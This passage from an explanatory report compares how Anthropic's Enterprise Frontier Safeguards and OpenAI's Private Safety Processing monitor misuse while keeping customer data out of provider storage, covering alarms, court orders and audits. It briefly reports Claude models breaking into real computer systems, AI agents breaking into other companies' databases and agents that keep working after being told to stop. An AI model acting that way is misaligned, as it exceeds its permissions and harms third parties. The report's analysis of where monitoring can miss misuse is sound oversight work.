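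OpenAI is exploring the same techniques. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads its private infrastructure team, argues that these techniques can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also lists open problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Each update changes the fingerprint and needs fresh approval, and misuse detectors probably need frequent updates. A customer who disputes an alarm may want a person at the provider to look at the text, which the design prevents.

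Anthropic doesn't claim to use either technique in its September announcement or its API retention documentation. In the documentation, "Sealed Safety Data" is the name for the material that goes to the customer's storage, and doesn't refer to sealed hardware. Anthropic could be using confidential computing without having announced it. That would help against some intruders, but attestation gives customers no proof if they can't check it.

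### Is it really "zero data retention"?

*Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a post by MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, argues that "zero data custody" would be a better name than "zero data retention" because Anthropic gives up the stored copy but keeps permission to read the data. The post predates the beta and doesn't separate reading by software from reading by staff. Its warning that Anthropic "can look at" the data is therefore too broad for customers who choose fully automated review, though its objection to the name doesn't depend on that mistake.

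Anthropic explains in its documentation that "not stored" under EFS means "not stored by Anthropic". The older zero data retention (ZDR) term also covered only Anthropic's own storage, since customers were always free to keep logs themselves.

| Question about ordinary prompts | 30-day rule | Older ZDR | EFS with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider store them? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the arrangement require a stored copy? | Yes | No | Yes, held by the customer |
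| Can monitoring software reread last week's prompts? | Yes | No | Yes |

EFS matches the older ZDR in the first row and the 30-day rule in the other two. The label is literally accurate, but it can mislead anyone who remembers what it used to mean. Under EFS, a software company can still tell its clients "our AI provider stores nothing", at least for ordinary traffic, but it can no longer tell them "nobody keeps your prompts".

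### Court orders

Stored data can also end up in court. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

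OpenAI's duty to keep new logs lasted about four and a half months. In October the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September, with some exceptions, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

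OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect its ZDR customers because it had never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. An EFS customer gets much of the same benefit, since a court order to preserve Anthropic's stored logs should cover few or none from that customer.

The customer's own copy is less certain to be out of reach in a lawsuit against Anthropic. In American civil cases, a party has to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Some courts find control only if a company has a legal right to obtain a document, while others ask whether it could obtain the document in practice. A plaintiff could argue that Anthropic controls these files because its software opens them every day. Anthropic could answer that its access is for monitoring only, that its staff can't open the files and that the customer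 can end the access. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, but neither company had addressed the question when the comparison appeared.

A plaintiff could also skip that argument and subpoena the customer, which certainly has the files. More often, the plaintiff will be suing the customer. If a borrower sues a bank over a rejected loan, and the bank used Fable to assess the application, the stored prompts may be evidence. Once the bank expects the lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence, so it may have to keep those prompts beyond 30 days. Under the older ZDR, the bank could have chosen not to create that record.

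A customer that holds its own data receives any legal demand for it directly, so its lawyers can argue that a document is privileged or that the request is too broad. If a provider holds the data, the customer depends on the provider to tell it about a demand and perhaps to resist it. However, prompts still pass through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's terms still allow it to keep what the law requires, so a court could try to make the company keep copies from then on.

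### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Under EFS, the customer's own security team decides whether an alarm is real. How well that works depends on who is behind the misuse.

A customer has good reason to act if a criminal has stolen its key, because it is a victim too, or if an employee is secretly using Claude to attack another firm. Its staff may judge these cases better than Anthropic's reviewers would, since they know who was on shift and which projects are genuine. A member of the security team could be the culprit, but large companies already guard against that by having someone outside the team check its work.

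An AI agent that breaks into another company's database is a harder case. The customer running the agent will want to stop it but may not want anyone else to know, because admitting the break-in could bring a lawsuit and most of the harm fell on someone else. The customer might fix the fault and say it was a false alarm.

The arrangement is weakest if the customer's managers approved the misuse. The alert then goes to the organisation under suspicion, and nobody at Anthropic can read the text to check the organisation's explanation. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, and a large regulated bank is an unlikely front for a hacking group. The risk will probably grow as Anthropic admits more customers. Checks on individual requests still apply, whatever the customer's managers want.

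Honest customers may stop paying attention to the alarms. At the rates in the earlier worked example, a company that gets ten false alarms a month would see a real one about every eleven months, after roughly 110 false ones. An analyst who has closed a hundred harmless cases in a row may not read the next one carefully.

### What Anthropic must be told and what it can enforce

According to Abdullahi, the customer's security team sends a report back to Anthropic. Neither the September announcement nor the API retention documentation sets a deadline for this report, lists what it must contain or gives a penalty for failing to send it. To judge whether the system works, Anthropic would need to know at least whether someone reviewed the case, what they concluded, what they did about it and whether anyone outside the customer's company was harmed. A customer could provide all of this without sharing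 any prompts.

Anthropic can pressure a customer that ignores alerts by suspending its account. It could also block requests to its best models when a customer's storage fails or alerts go unanswered, as it already does when a customer's retention settings don't qualify.

Knowing when to use these powers is difficult. Because most alarms are false, suspending customers over unexplained alarms would mostly punish honest customers. But waiting for the customer to judge an alarm leaves the decision with the party that may be at fault. Anthropic could set a deadline for replies and ask for more evidence if alarms continue. If it still had doubts, an outside reviewer acceptable to both sides could read the text. Banks already give auditors access to confidential records, so the request wouldn't be unusual.

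Anthropic is further removed from the monitoring on Bedrock and the Google-managed version, because the cloud company runs it. It is unclear whether Anthropic learns of an alert on those routes unless the customer or the cloud company reports it. Amazon and Google can cut off a customer themselves, but they earn money from that customer and didn't design the model.

### Patterns that span several customers

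EFS allows the monitoring software to link requests within one customer's traffic. Linking them across customers is harder because each customer's text is stored separately, perhaps under a separate key.

Suppose a criminal group has stolen keys from several companies. Each company's security team sees only its own account and has no right to look at the others. Only the organisation that runs the monitoring could connect the cases. To do that, it needs to carry some information from one customer's case to another's, such as the type of attack or the name of the target. Some customers would readily accept this, but a law firm might refuse because the name of a target could reveal who its client is.

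Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether EFS makes such comparisons. Even if it does, Anthropic, Amazon and Google each monitor different routes, so they would have to share findings to detect a pattern that spans all three. Safety Cases could help because, with customers' agreement, a provider could compare them without opening anyone's conversations. Without some such arrangement, nobody is responsible for detecting the whole pattern.

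### The temporary exemption

The gap is wider for customers with the temporary exemption, which lets them use the Fable models with ZDR while they wait for EFS. Classifiers still check each of their requests, Fable's built-in safeguards still apply, and Anthropic may still keep flagged sessions. But the June rule was meant to create a store of unflagged text that software could search for patterns across requests, and no such store exists for these customers.

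That is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, in which Anthropic called retention essential. The exemption had lasted 83 days when the beta opened, and it continues for eligible customers who have not yet moved to EFS. The 30-day rule had applied to working models for only about nine weeks when the exemption began. Some customers have therefore had Fable for longer without stored data than with it.

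Anthropic could say that retention is essential across its customers as a whole but that a short gap is tolerable for carefully chosen ones. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse by customers but works less well for stolen accounts, because careful selection doesn't stop thieves from taking customers' keys. The exemption suggests that Anthropic regards stored data as very useful rather than indispensable, at least for a few months.

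The "temporary" exemption may also turn out not to be temporary. The API documentation rules out the older ZDR on covered models unless Anthropic has "expressly authorized" it, and sets no time limit on that authorisation, so Anthropic could let an important customer keep the exemption after EFS becomes widely available. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many organisations have the exemption or whether any misuse was discovered among them.

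### Independent checks

An outside auditor could settle several of these doubts by testing whether copies disappear from Anthropic's servers after the transfer, whether any employee can access the text, and whether the monitoring software sends out anything besides alerts. The auditor could also plant harmless test cases and measure how many the system catches and how many the customers investigate.

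Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one for EFS since. The banks' security chiefs examined the plans closely, but as future customers they were mainly concerned with confidentiality. The people most likely to suffer from a missed attack are outside those companies. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, but that review concerned the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, not EFS.

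## How does OpenAI's system compare?

OpenAI sells its models to many of the same companies as Anthropic and faced the same problem in the summer of 2026. Its customers wanted zero data retention (ZDR), but checking each request separately could miss misuse spread across many requests. OpenAI's solution, Private Safety Processing (PSP), is more like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) than news reports in August suggested. The two systems differ most in what the provider learns when an alarm goes off.

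### What OpenAI announced in August

On 19 August, OpenAI told eligible API customers that it would continue to offer ZDR as its models became more capable. It also previewed PSP, which it was testing with early customers. The announcement describes the system roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's outputs stay in storage that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together, in addition to the existing checks on each one.
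3. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account.
5. The customer investigates using its own records, and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

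OpenAI listed dangers much like those Anthropic listed, including people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, work together across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. OpenAI also wanted to catch AI agents that keep working after the user has told them to stop.

The announcement criticises "some recent frontier-model deployments" for requiring customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It doesn't name Anthropic, but Anthropic's 30-day rule was the obvious target.

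Consumers do not benefit from the new system. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans keep their existing data settings, and ZDR never applied to them.

### What OpenAI had delivered by November

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By 23 November, its developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP among its data controls, without labeling it a preview. It is unclear whether the rollout began on time or how many customers have the system.

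The documentation cites an appendix of the white paper, so the paper presumably exists. It also refers customers to a separate guide for the "technical and operational requirements" of PSP. Neither document appears to be publicly available. Without them, an outsider can't tell how long a customer has to store its text, where the monitoring software runs or how it gets permission to read the files. Anthropic's public documentation also has gaps, but it at least lists which features work under EFS.

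### The choices in OpenAI's documentation

OpenAI keeps most API customers' prompts and outputs in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs through either Zero Data Retention, which also stops OpenAI from saving responses for later use, or Modified Abuse Monitoring, which still lets customers use features that need storage.

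PSP adds two arrangements to these, and OpenAI has a third, called Safety Retention, for serious cases.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores for monitoring | Can its staff read the text? | How a customer comes to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Prompts and outputs, normally for up to 30 days | The documentation doesn't rule it out | By default |
| ZDR | Nothing, apart from suspected child abuse images | Only those images | OpenAI approves a request |
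| ZDR with PSP | The same as ZDR; the text is in the customer's storage | Only those images | The customer sets up storage and meets OpenAI's requirements |
| Private Retention with PSP | Prompts and outputs, in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it, apart from those images | OpenAI gives written notice |
| Safety Retention | Prompts and outputs that its classifiers flag | Yes | OpenAI gives written notice |

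Private Retention, part of what OpenAI now sells as PSP, was previously called "Eyes Off". It resembles Anthropic's June rule in that the provider stores the text and searches it with software. The documentation sets no separate time limit for these logs. If the limit for ordinary monitoring logs applies, OpenAI would normally keep them for up to 30 days too. The main difference is that Anthropic's reviewers could read flagged conversations under the June rule, while Private Retention excludes human review unless the law requires it.

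OpenAI is inconsistent about how much text Private Retention covers. In its general description, OpenAI implies that it stores all of a customer's content. But in its notes on the Decisions API, it mentions keeping only "flagged content and a sample of requests", and says the same policy applies to the Responses API, one of the main ways software connects to its models.

Keeping only a sample of requests would be better for privacy but could make slow attacks much harder to detect. In the earlier example, pooling 200 misuse requests from one account gave an 88% chance of detection. If the provider had kept a random tenth of them, it would have only 20 to pool, and the chance would fall to about 4%. OpenAI doesn't say how large its sample is. The real drop would probably be smaller, because OpenAI would also have any flagged requests and could add up the scores of requests whose text it had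 discarded.

The November documentation also doesn't say who controls the keys to Private Retention logs, only that the logs are encrypted. In August, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to any text it stored under PSP, and that its staff would have no copy of the keys. OpenAI lets customers use their own keys for "application state", meaning data it saves so that a feature can work, but it treats abuse monitoring logs as a separate kind of data. If OpenAI controls the keys to those logs, customers depend on its internal rules to stop its staff from reading them. Even if customers controlled the keys, the monitoring software would still need access to the logs, as it does under EFS.

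### When OpenAI can withdraw ZDR

OpenAI reserves the right in its documentation to make models ineligible for ZDR "for specific customers", as long as it tells them in writing beforehand.

OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention without giving a reason. But it can impose Safety Retention only if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and it then stores and reads only what its classifiers flag.

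This gives OpenAI a way to investigate a customer it doesn't trust. Suppose PSP repeatedly reports serious cyber misuse at a company whose managers insist that nothing is wrong. OpenAI can't read the text already in the company's storage, but it can put the company on Safety Retention and read what its classifiers flag from then on. But it has to warn the company first, so a guilty customer could stop or move to another provider before OpenAI collects any evidence.

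Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic designates a model, publishes its name and applies the rule to every customer without an exemption, so customers can check the list before signing a contract. OpenAI can choose individual customers and inform only them, so nobody outside the company can tell how often, if ever, it has done this. OpenAI's documentation lists no model that has lost ZDR for everyone.

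OpenAI's wording would also let it withdraw ZDR from a model that a customer already uses, whereas a company could avoid Anthropic's June rule by not upgrading. OpenAI sets no minimum notice period, so a customer's only protection against a sudden change may be the terms it has negotiated in its contract.

OpenAI lists 13 API services as eligible for ZDR, including speech and image generation, but only the Responses, Chat Completions and Decisions APIs as eligible for Private Retention and Safety Retention. OpenAI therefore probably expects to use these two arrangements mainly for its general-purpose models.

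### Suspected child abuse images

American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If its classifier detects possible abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check, even if the customer has ZDR or Private Retention.

A classifier can be wrong, so an OpenAI reviewer may see an innocent image. A children's hospital that sends clinical photographs to a model would need to consider this, whatever its contract says about retention. Removing the human check would be worse, since OpenAI might then report doctors to the authorities because of a classifier's mistake.

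OpenAI notes that other providers of frontier models have the same legal duty. Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions is much broader than the one OpenAI states for customers with ordinary ZDR, because it covers text as well as images and Anthropic doesn't promise to warn the customer. However, Safety Retention allows OpenAI to keep flagged text after giving notice.

### The two systems side by side

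The table compares both forms of PSP with EFS for a customer that has chosen all three EFS options: its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. The entries on alerts under PSP come from OpenAI's August announcement, because the November documentation doesn't cover them.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | EFS with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the stored text? | In storage the customer controls | On OpenAI's infrastructure | In the customer's Amazon or Google account |
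| Who controls the keys? | Presumably the customer | The customer, according to the August plan; the documentation doesn't say | The customer |
| Who runs the monitoring? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, Amazon or Google, depending on the route |
| What does the provider learn from an alarm? | Its category and severity | Its category and severity | What the customer reports; any automatic notice is undocumented |
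| What does the customer receive? | A full alert | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or outputs |
| Who reviews the text? | The customer | The customer, if it has kept its own copy | The customer |
| Who can restrict the account? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| What are the exceptions? | Suspected child abuse images | The same images, and any human review the law requires | Legal duties and possibly flagged sessions |
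| Who could get it in late November? | Approved customers that meet OpenAI's requirements | Customers to whom OpenAI gives notice | Eligible organisations, in a public beta |

Private Retention could leave some customers unable to investigate alerts. OpenAI expects customers to do this using their own systems, but a company that chose ZDR because it wanted no copies may have kept no logs. It would then receive an alert about text that it no longer has and that OpenAI's staff aren't allowed to read. To avoid this, it would need to start keeping its own logs when OpenAI notified it of the change.

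### Who receives the alarm

OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether it or the customer is alerted first. Both receive a signal, and OpenAI gets its own whether or not the customer chooses to report the alarm. Under EFS, Anthropic sends flags "directly to the customer", whose own staff then handle them.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't say that it learns nothing. On its direct route, Anthropic runs the software that creates the alarms, so its systems probably handle Safety Cases in some form. Anthropic kept classifier results even under its older ZDR terms, so it probably keeps a count of EFS alarms too, but it hasn't published what it keeps.

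If Anthropic does rely on customers to report, OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better. A company using a model to attack others could ignore a Safety Case or call it a false alarm. Under PSP, OpenAI would still know that the company had set off, say, six serious cyber alarms in a month.

OpenAI might also notice that several customers had the same kind of alarm in the same week, which could mean a criminal group is using stolen keys. Categories and severities are crude evidence for this because they don't include the target's name or the attacker's methods. At most, OpenAI could use them to identify which customers to contact.

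Deciding whether to suspend an account on so little information is difficult. In the earlier example with a million innocent cases, the detector produced about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Suppose it rates 5% of the false alarms and 80% of the real ones as severe. Of the severe alarms OpenAI would see, about 50 would be false and seven real, or about one real alarm in eight. These rates are invented, but a provider that suspended accounts on severity alone could easily cut off more honest customers than attackers.

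OpenAI would therefore need a much more accurate detector or help from the customer. It lets customers share text to clear up a mistake, but a law firm may be unable to hand over a client's documents, even to get its account back. The firm is better off with EFS because its own staff can dismiss a false alarm before any suspension.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, calls OpenAI's architecture entirely workable and says verification is the hard part. He also points out that ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer instead of removing it. This applies equally to EFS.

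### How the August contrast held up

OpenAI announced its system while Anthropic's customers were still complaining about the 30-day rule, and most coverage contrasted the two companies. Channel Insider's headline, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, is typical. A reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic kept all customer data while OpenAI kept none.

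Neither half of that claim was accurate. OpenAI keeps ordinary API customers' text for up to 30 days by default, much as Anthropic does. Anthropic still offered ZDR on its older models, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* two days after the announcement.

The contrast was fair for one important group, companies that had zero data retention (ZDR) and wanted the best model. In August, OpenAI offered them ZDR on its most advanced models, while Anthropic required them to either accept 30 days of storage, with possible human review, or use an older model.

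Some later coverage overstated the difference. Both companies had offered ZDR before that summer, and in August OpenAI previewed a way to monitor ZDR customers more closely. The introduction to Willing's September article nonetheless describes Anthropic as following "OpenAI's adoption of ZDR".

Gogia gave a more careful account of the disagreement in August, arguing that both companies accepted monitoring but differed over how much original text a provider needs. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to receive the alert. That described the June rule well, but EFS has since made it out of date. An EFS customer can now keep the case material too, and Anthropic may learn less from an alert than OpenAI does.

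Each company has moved towards the other's position. Anthropic now lets eligible customers store the text themselves and prevent Anthropic's reviewers from seeing it. OpenAI's monitoring now relies on stored text, and its documentation allows OpenAI to store some customers' text itself. It is unclear whether OpenAI already claimed that right in August, when it criticised providers that required such storage.

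When the EFS beta opened, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) described the change as a softening, which is about right.

The companies still treat customers outside the new systems differently. Suppose a medium-sized software firm has ZDR with both providers but doesn't qualify for EFS or the temporary exemption. To use Fable 5.2, it has to let Anthropic or a cloud company store its prompts for 30 days. With OpenAI, it keeps ordinary ZDR unless it receives a notice, and even then Private Retention would normally keep people from reading its text. OpenAI still has the better privacy terms for this firm, provided OpenAI seldom uses its right to withdraw them.
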